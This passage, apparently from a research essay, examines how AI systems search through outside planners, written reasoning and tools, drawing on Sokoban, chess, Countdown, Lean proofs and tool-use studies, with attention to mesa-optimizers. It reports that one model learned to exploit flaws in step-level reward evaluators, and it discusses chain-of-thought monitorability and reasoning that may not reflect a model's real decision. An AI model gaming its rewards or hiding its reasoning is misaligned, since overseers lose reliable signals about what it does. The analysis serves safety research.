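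Sokoban would be a good game in which to complete the experiment. Its rules are simple enough that researchers can write the world model as code, which removes the risk that a learned model does some of the planning. They also know where a DRC stores its routes and how to edit them. Compute shouldn't be a serious obstacle either. Chung and colleagues trained a DRC in about two days on a workstation with two graphics cards, and they estimate about ten days for MuZero with 100 simulations per move.

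## What happens when language models are trained to carry out the search themselves?

The game-playing models described so far were either called by search code or had to search in their activations. A language model can do either, and it can also search in the text it writes. It can write down a candidate, judge it and try a different one, and everything it writes becomes input to its next forward pass.

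When a language model searches by writing text, its learned weights carry out the search over many forward passes, with a readable record between them. This differs from both search by an outside planner and search done entirely inside the network.

### Code that searches through a model's ideas

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, built an outside search around GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search can go like this:

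1. The code gives GPT-4 the numbers and asks for possible next steps. One proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. The code asks GPT-4 three times whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24. GPT-4 answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The code keeps the five sets with the best ratings and repeats the process. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

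Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps once, without search, it solved 4%. About 60% of those attempts had already failed after the first step, and nothing in the method made GPT-4 go back. Even when Yao and colleagues gave it 100 attempts per puzzle and counted a success if any of them was right, it solved 49%.

GPT-4 proposes the steps, works out which numbers remain and rates each remaining set, while the code decides which sets to pursue. When rating a set, GPT-4 can look ahead a little in text, such as by checking that 5 + 5 + 14 makes 24. *Tree of Thoughts* involved no training, so its search can't have changed what GPT-4 computes in a forward pass, and the paper therefore doesn't test the 2019 suggestion.

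### Search written out as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the steps of a search as well as its results, whereas AlphaZero learned only from the results. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Twelve hand-written search procedures produced 500,000 records of attempts, including dead ends, and only 57% of the records reached a solution. The model, which had 250 million weights, learned to write such records. They trained an identical model on 500,000 correct solutions with no detours.

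On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%. The first model did slightly worse than the written procedures did on average, but its task was harder because it had to do its own arithmetic, and it made about two mistakes per attempt. The procedures used code to compute the result of each step.

One record shows a search for 18 from the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44. It lists five possible first steps, including 74 − 44 = 30 and 74 − 24 = 50. The search then explores the numbers left by the first of these (24, 36 and 30) and leaves those from the second (36, 44 and 50) until last. The record does not include a reason for this order, but the order fits the scoring rules in the code, which favour sets whose sum is close to the target or one of its factors. The first set adds up to 90 and the second to 130.

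Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out these scores and the rule for discarding options so that the model could form its own and improve them. A reader of the model's output can therefore see which options it tried, but not the evaluation that determined their order.

The researchers then trained the model further, using only its successful attempts in one version and a reward for correct, short ones in another. This raised its score on new problems by 5 to 6 percentage points. The model also solved about 36% of a set of problems that the human-written search procedures had failed on when they produced the records, and about 4% of a set that none of the twelve procedures could solve. In the version trained with a reward, the model's choice of states to visit became less similar to that of the procedures it had first imitated.

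A full record of the search for a problem with five numbers can run to 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but this model could handle only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that the training records therefore have to come from shorter searches, which solve fewer problems.

### One chess model with both kinds of search

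Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, tried both approaches at Google DeepMind with a single model. The model has 2.7 billion weights and learned only from board games written as text. Given a chess position, it can list the legal moves, estimate the chance of winning with each, and write out the position that follows a move.

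In the outside version, code runs a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaZero's and calls the model at each new position. The code doesn't need the rules of chess, because the model supplies the legal moves and the next position. If the code can't parse one of the model's answers, it avoids that branch.

| Chess player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| Model without tree search | 2,923 |
| With 100 simulations | 2,988 |
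| With 500 simulations | 3,131 |
| With 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |
| Stockfish, highest level tested | 3,474 |

Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are not accurate, because they come from a scale for fast games and the model with tree search is too slow to play at that speed. The ratings within their own tournament, which don't depend on that scale, rise by similar amounts, with gains of 68 points for 100 simulations and 340 for 2,000.

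The rating without tree search is high partly because the model learned its estimates from Stockfish, as the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues did. The model also scores the legal moves before choosing one, which is a search one move deep.

For the text version, Schultz and colleagues trained the same model further on a mixture that included written-out search trees, again with values from Stockfish. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how deep to search. In a single call, the model writes down its best moves, the positions they lead to and the values of those positions. It then carries the values back to the starting position and chooses a move. In one example, its first estimates favour a move to d6, but after following its top three moves one step further, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

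The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and the model played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. Its ratings aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers stopped these games once one side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns. Without that rule, the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions.

A tree of the right shape shows that the model follows the format, but not that its final move depends on the values in the tree. The improvement with larger trees suggests that it does, but a longer output also gives the model more forward passes, which it could use to compute something else. A direct test would change one value in the written tree and check whether the final move changes, much as activation patching did for the squares in Leela's network.

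### Why reasoning models search in text

Gandhi's and Schultz's teams both gave their models examples of searches to imitate. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can learn to explore alternatives without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned this way after an attempt to copy AlphaZero had failed.

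In that attempt, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into steps, used a tree search guided by a learned evaluator to look for good sequences of steps, and then trained both the model and the evaluator on the results. Text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and when DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre answers. The evaluator was also hard to train, so repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model as they had with AlphaZero. DeepSeek also had trouble with evaluators that score single reasoning steps, partly because the model learned to exploit their mistakes.

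DeepSeek says that these failures don't rule the methods out, and that tree search can still improve answers after training if a good evaluator is available. *DeepSearch* (2025) reports that tree search also worked during training. It says its model, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, the best result for that size, and took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. DeepSeek's experience is therefore evidence that the approach is difficult, but it doesn't show that the approach can't work for text.

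What worked for DeepSeek was plain reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and code gives each response a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer. Training then uses each response's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the whole of each correct response more likely, including any dead ends the model wrote down and abandoned. If trying an approach and dropping it leads to correct answers more often, the model will do it more, without anyone having to write a search procedure or score the individual steps.

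DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero in this way alone. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and explored alternative solutions. To check whether these habits came from other reasoning models' text, DeepSeek repeated the training on a smaller model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The smaller model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-trained version.

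Once a model has learned to reason in text, other models can learn from what it writes. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on R1's responses, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone.

### Does outside search still win in formal mathematics?

Outside search still adds a lot of strength in board games, as the ratings above show. It should also suit formal mathematics, because in Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program can check every step. This gives the search an exact world model and an exact test for success, as in chess.

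*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes tree search over individual proof steps as the first approach to automating Lean proofs. Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof from a language model and the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof was part of the system that earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar system that uses Monte Carlo tree search and a learned evaluator.

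By 2026 such systems no longer led. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university competition, AlphaProof had solved 56%. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading programs instead write a whole proof and then revise it using the checker's error messages. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several programs on the leaderboard were claimed to have solved all 672 problems by the end of September. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle left gaps in both of the research-paper proofs it received, after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other, while a system of language-model agents completed both.

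In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested how little structure the written code needs. Their program gives a language model access to the proof checker Lean and keeps it working until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out. It doesn't tell the model how to divide up the problem or which attempt to pursue. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of the PutnamBench problems. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 598 at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, whose code assigns parts of a proof to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model in the best of four runs, at $1.47 per problem.

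The second comparison is more informative because both programs use the same language model. It suggests that hand-designed workflows add little when the model can work for long enough. AlphaProof and Aristotle differ from the newer programs in their models as well as their search, so their results don't show that tree search itself became a disadvantage. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model in a tree search and in a simple loop, with equal compute.

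Written code still matters in these programs, mainly as the checker. When Requena and colleagues built their agent up piece by piece, feedback from the checker improved it more than anything else they added. A loop that has the model generate proofs until one passes is also an outside search, though of the crudest kind. But the model now chooses, in its text, which idea to try next, whereas in AlphaProof's kind of search the code did this.

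### Does written reasoning count as outside search?

Written reasoning, like outside search, leaves a record people can read. A reader can see directly when a model drops an approach in its chain of thought. Taufeeque and colleagues had to work out what the Sokoban network's channels store before they could see it drop a route.

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, while a language model learns its own during training. AlphaZero's code ensures that it plays the move with the most visits, but no code ensures that a language model's answer follows from the reasoning written before it. The model might settle on an answer before it starts to write, or compare options in its activations and write down only the winner. R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers in the required format, so it did not directly reward reasoning that described how the model reached them.

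A model that compares options in text may qualify as a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, if the text counts as part of the system. Its learned weights generate the options, score them and choose one. Training reasoning models is in this sense the opposite of hard-coding optimization, because it rewards the model for learning to search. Any safety benefit comes from people being able to read the search.

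Training a model to give correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can read its reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Newer models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

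Searching in text might reduce a model's need to search in its activations, since a long calculation is easier to spread over thousands of forward passes than to fit into one. In the extended toy model, text would be another source of *e*. But a forward pass still chooses every token, and forward passes also produce the chess model's estimates for each move. Look-ahead within a forward pass could improve the written search, just as it can improve a tree search.

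A change in architecture could also make search in activations easier. Unlike an ordinary language model, a *looped transformer* runs a block of layers several times on its own output before it writes anything, much as the Sokoban network applies the same weights repeatedly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that OpenAI uses this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

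## Does a language model with tools do less of the computation itself?

A language model that can call tools can leave a calculation to ordinary code. If the 2019 suggestion about game-playing systems also applies to language models, such a model should do less of the computation itself. In experiments, models with a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs the model writes, leave out some of the reasoning they would otherwise write down. It is unknown whether their forward passes also compute less.

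A code interpreter differs slightly from a chess engine or a route planner because the model writes the program that runs. But many of these programs are simple searches that test every candidate, and the calculation still happens outside the network.

### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Researchers often call this behaviour *cognitive offloading*, which broadly means leaving a tool to do some thinking that the model could have done itself, but they don't all use the term in the same way. Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, use it for models that call tools needlessly on simple tasks, while Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, use it for tool access that suppresses a model's own reasoning.

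A model can call a tool without doing less of the computation itself. In one of Fang and Sun's examples, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour and burns from 1:00 to 5:00. The model writes that 4 hours times 2 centimetres is 8 centimetres, and then calls Python to multiply 4 by 2. The model had already worked out the answer, so the call was unnecessary and replaced none of its computation.

At least three quantities could fall when a model gets a tool:

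- how much of the reasoning the model writes out;
- how well the model does when researchers take the tool away;
- how much of the computation its activations carry out while the tool is available.

How much a model writes, how well it does without the tool, and how much computation its activations show don't necessarily decrease together. A model might write less because it does several steps at once in its forward passes, in which case it computes more inside the network. It might do badly without a tool only because it keeps trying to call one. The 2019 suggestion concerns what a network learns to do within its weights, so the activations are the most direct evidence, but nearly all the published results concern how much models write or how well they do without tools.

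### How much of the reasoning does the model write?

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, once with a Python interpreter and once without. GPT-5 picked the problems, which were meant to be ones where code helps but isn't sufficient. GPT-5 also compared each correct solution with a reference solution and counted the reference steps that were missing.

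| Model | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Steps missing without tool | Steps missing with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 45.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 38.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% | 40.9% |
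| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 50.9% | 52.8% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 48.8% |

The share of missing steps rose for every model, but never by more than 5 points. It was already high without the tool, partly because a correct solution can use different steps from the reference solution. The tool also let most models solve more problems, and the additional problems were probably harder. Unless each model was scored on the same problems with and without the tool, this difference in difficulty could account for some of the increase.

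One of the problems is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few pairings by algebra and then wrote a script to test the rest. The script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

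The answer is correct, but the script can't test infinitely many integers. A short argument would have reduced the problem to ten cases. If the smallest integer is *n*, two of the products always add up to more than 2*n*², while the third is at most (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5), so the sum is too large from *n* = 11 onwards. The model used code for the search but left out the reasoning needed to make it conclusive.

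Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found a similar shift in the kinds of mistakes. With the interpreter, the models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic, but in nearly all cases they made more unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions and chose wrong strategies more often. Fewer solutions were free of mistakes.

These results depend heavily on GPT-5. It selected the problems, counted the missing steps, compared the solutions and classified the mistakes, and it was also one of the seven models tested. Two of the researchers checked its selection on a sample of 40 problems. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems in the sample that it had judged suitable.

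GPT-5's direct comparisons were also less consistent than the results on missing steps. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions to the same problem and preferred the one without the tool for five of the models. It slightly preferred the one with the tool for o4-mini, and preferred it in 58.6% of cases for Claude Opus 4. Accuracy improved most for these two models, and Claude Opus 4 called the interpreter on 99.8% of the problems, more often than any other model.

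The researchers then read 70 solutions themselves, the ten from each model that the automatic measures rated worst. They found that the tool's output had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. So the effect is real, but the automatic measures often flag solutions that don't show it. The researchers also report that reasoning gets worse as the number of tool calls rises. The calls could cause this, or harder problems could lead to both more calls and weaker arguments.

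### What happens without the tool?

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task they could lengthen without making any single step harder. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) A hidden rule turns a row of bits into one output bit. The rule is a list of terms, and each term equals 1 only if its own switch bit and three particular data bits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

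The model sees the first *g* terms and 32 example rows with their outputs, and has to find the three data bits in the next term. There are 12 data bits, so a random guess is right once in 220 tries. The examples all have the next term's switch on and every later switch off, which makes a simple method possible:

1. For each row, work out which known terms equal 1.
2. If an odd number of them do, flip the output bit. The result is the value of the unknown term in that row.
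3. Look at the rows where that value is 1. The three data bits must be on in all of them, so discard every bit that is off in any of them.

At a depth of *g* = 15, the first step means checking 480 terms, and at *g* = 255 it means checking 8,160. These are the numbers of correct answers from two frontier models:

| Model | Depth 15 | Depth 127 | Depth 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | 10 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
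| GPT-5.6 Sol, can run code | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 44 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 6 of 10 | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, can run code | 10 of 10 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors ended four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at depth 255.)

Koplow and colleagues also tested two small Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, by taking the tool away partway through. After a model had solved a problem at depth 31 by running code, they left its working program and the output in the conversation. They then gave it new examples for depth 32 and said it could no longer run anything. The model could make one prediction and revise it up to three times.

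Over 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy was 0.2% on its first prediction and 0% after its revisions. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 0.4%. Random guessing would give about 0.45%. A correct program and several chances to revise therefore did not help models that had to do the calculation themselves.

This control shows that the benefit comes from running the code. It doesn't show that having the tool made the models do less of the computation themselves. Without the tool, they were close to guessing at depth 31, so the interpreter did a calculation they couldn't do instead of replacing one of theirs.

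The token counts from the same experiment are also hard to translate into computation because they include earlier text that a model reads again after each tool call. At depth 31, models with 4 billion weights needed several calls and used up to about 35% more tokens in total than without tools, while models with 30 billion weights often used fewer. Koplow and colleagues report that the reasoning itself was shorter with the tool.

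### Where is the computation best done?

Running code requires a model to write a program, and writing it might improve the model's reasoning even if nothing ever ran it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two effects. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through graphs, and compared three methods:

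| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.21% |
| The model writes a program and works through it in text | 17.37% |
| Python runs the same program | 48.84% |

Writing a program made almost no difference until something other than the model ran it. Tong and colleagues explain the gap between the last two methods by splitting the problems according to whether the program is correct. Let *C* be the event that running the program gives the right answer. Let *e* be the model's error rate when it works through such a program, and *r* the rate at which it still gets the right answer when the program fails. The advantage of running the code is then

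$$\Pr(C)\,e - \Pr(\text{not } C)\,r = 33.08\% - 1.61\% = 31.47\%$$

The first term covers problems where the program was right but the model made a mistake following it. Since 48.84% of the programs were right, the models failed to follow about two thirds of the correct programs. The second term covers the rare problems where the model found the right answer despite a faulty program. The gap grew as the problems became harder.

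On tasks like these, a network gains little from learning to do the calculation itself. The hash game, in which only an exact calculation helps, led to the same conclusion about tree search. Most of the six models were small or fairly old, but Tong and colleagues report generally similar results from a more limited test on frontier models.

Their argument applies only once there is a program to run. The model still has to decide what to compute, and that decision matters more for agents that pursue goals through tools. In mathematics, the model also has to explain why the result answers the question, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found more mistakes in those explanations.

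### A penalty on tool calls moves the work back

In these three studies, researchers gave an already trained model a tool or took it away. Fang and Sun changed the training instead. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights and used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1, with 16 attempts at each problem. Their baseline rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for tool calls.

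AdaTIR adds a penalty for tool calls. It applies only to correct answers, and only on easy problems, which Fang and Sun define as those that the model gets right in more than 20% of its attempts. For *N* calls, out of a maximum of four, the penalty is

$$-\lambda \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{4}\right)$$

where λ sets its overall size. The first call costs 0.38λ and the fourth adds only 0.08λ, so the main incentive is to avoid calling the tool at all.

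Simply adding this penalty to the reward would cause trouble. If all 16 attempts were correct, the only differences between them would come from the number of calls, and training would push the model away from correct answers that used the tool more than average. Fang and Sun therefore calculate one advantage for correctness, *A*<sub>acc</sub>, and another for using few calls, *A*<sub>eff</sub>. For a correct answer they combine them as

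$$A = A_{\text{acc}} + 0.9 \times \text{clip}\big(A_{\text{eff}},\ \pm(0.99\,|A_{\text{acc}}| + \eta)\big)$$

The clip function keeps *A*<sub>eff</sub> within the given limits, and η is very small (0.0001), so the number of calls can shrink the advantage of a correct answer but will rarely reverse it.

Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts are correct, 4 of those 8 made one tool call, and no other attempt incurred a penalty. A correct answer without a call then has an advantage of 1.52, a correct answer with a call has 0.11, and a wrong answer has −1. Training still reinforces correct answers that used the tool and discourages wrong ones, but it reinforces correct answers that didn't use the tool about fourteen times as strongly as those that did.

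These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, AdaTIR | Calls per problem, baseline | Calls per problem, AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

On grade-school problems, AdaTIR almost stopped using the tool and became slightly more accurate. When Fang and Sun refused every tool call, it scored 4.8 percentage points higher than the baseline on AIME 2024. They conclude that the model had internalized reasoning it would otherwise have left to the tool.

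The 4.8-point lead is small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to about one and a half of them, averaged over 16 attempts. The way Fang and Sun disabled the tool also favours AdaTIR. The model could still write code, but received a message that its budget was exceeded and it should continue reasoning. A model that usually relies on the tool would get this message more often, and might then fail a problem it could have solved by itself.

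The penalty also made the model call the tool too rarely. Fang and Sun classified each version's mistakes, leaving out problems that both versions got wrong. On grade-school problems, 91.6% of AdaTIR's mistakes came from not using the tool when it was needed, compared with 32.8% of the baseline's. In one AIME problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model worked out small piles without code, got a pile of three wrong and inferred a false pattern. A few lines of code would have searched the game correctly.

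### What training rewards

A reward that depends only on correct answers is the same whether the model or a tool does the computation. In the extended toy model, outside search replaces search inside the network only if inside search is penalized. AdaTIR instead penalizes outside help, which gives the model a reason to do more of the work itself.

Developers have reason to add such a penalty because calls take time and tool errors can divert the model from the problem. Efforts to make models cheaper and faster may therefore leave less of the computation to outside tools.

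This pressure should be weakest for long calculations. Koplow and colleagues found that their programs ran in under a second and often reduced the number of tokens the larger models used. AdaTIR's penalty doesn't apply to the hardest problems, which the model gets right in at most 20% of its attempts. The work most likely to move back into the model is short and simple, such as multiplying 4 by 2.

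Some work can't move from tools back into the model. When Fang and Sun applied the same penalty to a model that answers questions using a search engine, its average number of search calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. A model can't work out a fact it has never learned, which is one reason some designs keep facts in an outside database.

Even in mathematics, much of the work that moved from tools back to the model went into written text. In Fang and Sun's examples, the model writes out the algebra line by line instead of calling a solver, so people can still read it. The results don't show how much work also moved into the model's forward passes.

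### An unused ability or a missing one?

As long as the tool works, a model that can do a calculation but uses the tool instead looks the same as one that never learned how. The difference matters for the 2019 suggestion, which is about what a network *learns*. A network that has learned to search but relies on a tool could still search when the tool fails.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested the same weights with and without the interpreter, so the interpreter can only have changed which abilities the models used, not removed any. They also trained GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions that used the tool but still gave a full argument. Its share of missing steps when using the tool then fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, below the 48.1% measured without any tool. GPT-4.1 had written the preferred solutions itself when instructed to treat code results only as hints, which suggests that it could already give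 full arguments while using the tool.

Koplow and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 without tools. If it does less of the computation itself when it runs code at that depth, it is therefore not using an ability it has. At depth 127 of the same task, it almost always failed without tools, so it lacked the ability.

AdaTIR and its baseline have different weights, so they could differ in what they learned to do or only in habit, and the results with refused tool calls don't show which. A cleaner test would leave the tool out of the prompt. If the baseline then matched AdaTIR, it had the ability and wasn't using it. If it still did worse, a short period of training without tools might show whether it had the ability, since a model should recover an existing skill faster than it learns a new one.

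That would still compare two models trained with a tool. To find out whether the tool prevented an ability from developing, researchers would also need a third model trained for just as long without a tool.

### What do the activations compute?

A brief literature search found no study that measures how much of a calculation happens in a model's activations with and without a tool. The 2019 suggestion therefore appears to be untested for language models by this measure. According to *Structured but Silent* (2026), research on the activations of tool-using models has mainly examined whether a model will call a tool and whether the call will fail.

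*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested six models without tools to find out which tasks each could do alone. It then trained probes to predict this from a model's activations before the model had written anything. Given one task that a model could do alone and one that it couldn't, the probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

A model's activations therefore contain information about whether it needs help. That information may only be a sign of difficulty, such as the length of the numbers in the question, and it doesn't show whether the model starts the calculation anyway.

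*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it keeps the request fixed and changes which tools are available. For each of 15 tools, the researchers ran a request that called for that tool, first with the full list of tools and then with that tool deleted. They used each run's activations at the end of the prompt to predict which replacement the model would choose. At the last layer, only one of the two sets of activations gave the right prediction in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the set recorded after the deletion.

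The list of available tools therefore affects what a model computes before it writes its first word. But the experiment is about which tool the model picks, not how much of the tool's work the model does itself.

Written reasoning can't fill this gap, because a model may decide to call a tool before it writes any reasons. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies tool use in reasoning models as a case where the written reasoning may justify a decision already present in the activations.

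A direct test could use problems with an intermediate result that a model can compute in its forward passes, such as a sum it needs for a later step. Researchers would give the model each problem twice, once with a calculator in its list of tools and once with an irrelevant tool, such as a weather service, instead. They would then probe the activations at the end of the prompt for the intermediate result. If the calculator reduces the model's own computation, the probe should be less accurate when the calculator is listed.

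Researchers would then need to use activation patching to check that the model uses the result and doesn't merely store it. This version of the test would only show whether the model leaves an ability unused. To study what the model learns, researchers would train two copies from the same starting point, one with a calculator and one without, and compare their activations on questions where neither has a tool.

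## Can the objective be read from a tree search whose evaluator is learned?

Writing the search by hand might also make the learned objective easier to find. When Hubinger and colleagues proposed hard-coded optimization in 2019, a reader asked how it would help if the danger comes from a wrong objective. One person replied that the proposal aims only to keep mesa-optimizers from appearing. Another thought the main benefit was that programmers get more access to the learned objective and more control over it. Programmers could train it directly towards a goal they want, or restrict its form. If the network had learned the search as well, they would first have to work out which of its weights represent the objective.

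This benefit depends on the learned parts doing only their intended jobs, with no mesa-optimizer inside them. The participant also warned that the learned objective might still be very wrong in situations unlike the training data.

AlphaZero's evaluator is easy to find because it is a single output of the network, and code can run it on any position. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, by contrast, whatever guides the choice between routes is spread across many channels. But AlphaZero's evaluator is a prediction of the game's result, not the objective itself. If it gives high scores to positions with an extra rook, that may be because extra rooks usually win games. To tell a correct prediction from a bias towards rooks, researchers would need positions where the extra rook doesn't help.

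### What the tree records

The tree shows each move's visit count and average score, and a reader can find the search's predicted line of play by following the most-visited move from each position. The rule that carries scores up the tree is a few lines of code, so a reader can also recompute every average from the scores below it.

The tree doesn't show why the network gave a *leaf* (a position at the bottom of the tree) the score it did, or why the policy network assigned the probabilities it did. Those probabilities sometimes conflict with the evaluator, as they do in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

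Suppose the search visits a move ten times. Two visits reach finished games that the player wins, and the rules score each of these as 1. The other eight reach unfinished positions, and the network scores each of these as 0.4. The average is

$$Q = \frac{2 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.4}{10} = 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52$$

Of this score, 0.20 comes from the rules of the game and 0.32 comes from the learned evaluator. A reader can check only the 0.20 against the rules and has to trust the network for the rest.

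More generally, let *f* be the share of visits that reach finished games, *r* the average result of those games and *v* the network's average score for the other positions. Then

$$Q = f\,r + (1 - f)\,v$$

If the network's scores are too high by δ on average, the move's average is too high by (1 − *f*)δ. The table keeps the scores from the example and sets δ to 0.3:

| Visits that reach a win | From the rules | From the network | Average | Error in the average |
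|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The share of visits that end at a learned score is a better measure of the evaluator's influence than the points it contributes. If the network had scored the eight unfinished positions as 0, it would have contributed no points, but it would still have supplied eight of the ten scores. The code could easily store this share next to the visit count for each move.

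Even ten finished games don't remove the network's influence, because its probabilities helped determine which lines the search followed. If the policy network gave the opponent's strong reply a very low probability, all ten wins might follow the same weak reply.

The top row of the table is the usual case in the middle of a chess game. If a search followed three moves in every position, 800 simulations would fill the tree to five plies and part of the sixth. Real searches follow some lines much further, but a game can easily have 60 plies left. Near the end of a game, more of the visits reach true results.

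The evaluator's training data also depend partly on the evaluator. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run that always played 20% of its self-play games to the end. In the other 80%, a side resigned if the system estimated that side's expected score at 5% or less. A game could therefore count as a loss because the evaluator had judged it lost. The games that were always finished provide a way to correct such judgments when they are wrong.

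In open-ended tasks, a search may never reach an ending that a rule can score. A program planning a product launch could compare thousands of sequences of prices, adverts and hires, but it would still need a learned evaluator for every leaf, since no rule could predict sales a year later. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can score a finished proof exactly.

### Which chess concepts predict the evaluator's scores?

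Since the tree doesn't show why a leaf got its score, researchers have looked for explanations inside the network. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict chess concepts from each of the AlphaZero network's 20 main layers, at many points during the network's training. The concepts included the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluator and 116 others, such as forks and pins. After 64,000 training steps, the activations from layer 10 onwards accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score.

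A probe can find information that the evaluator doesn't use, so they also tried to predict the evaluator's output directly from a few concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

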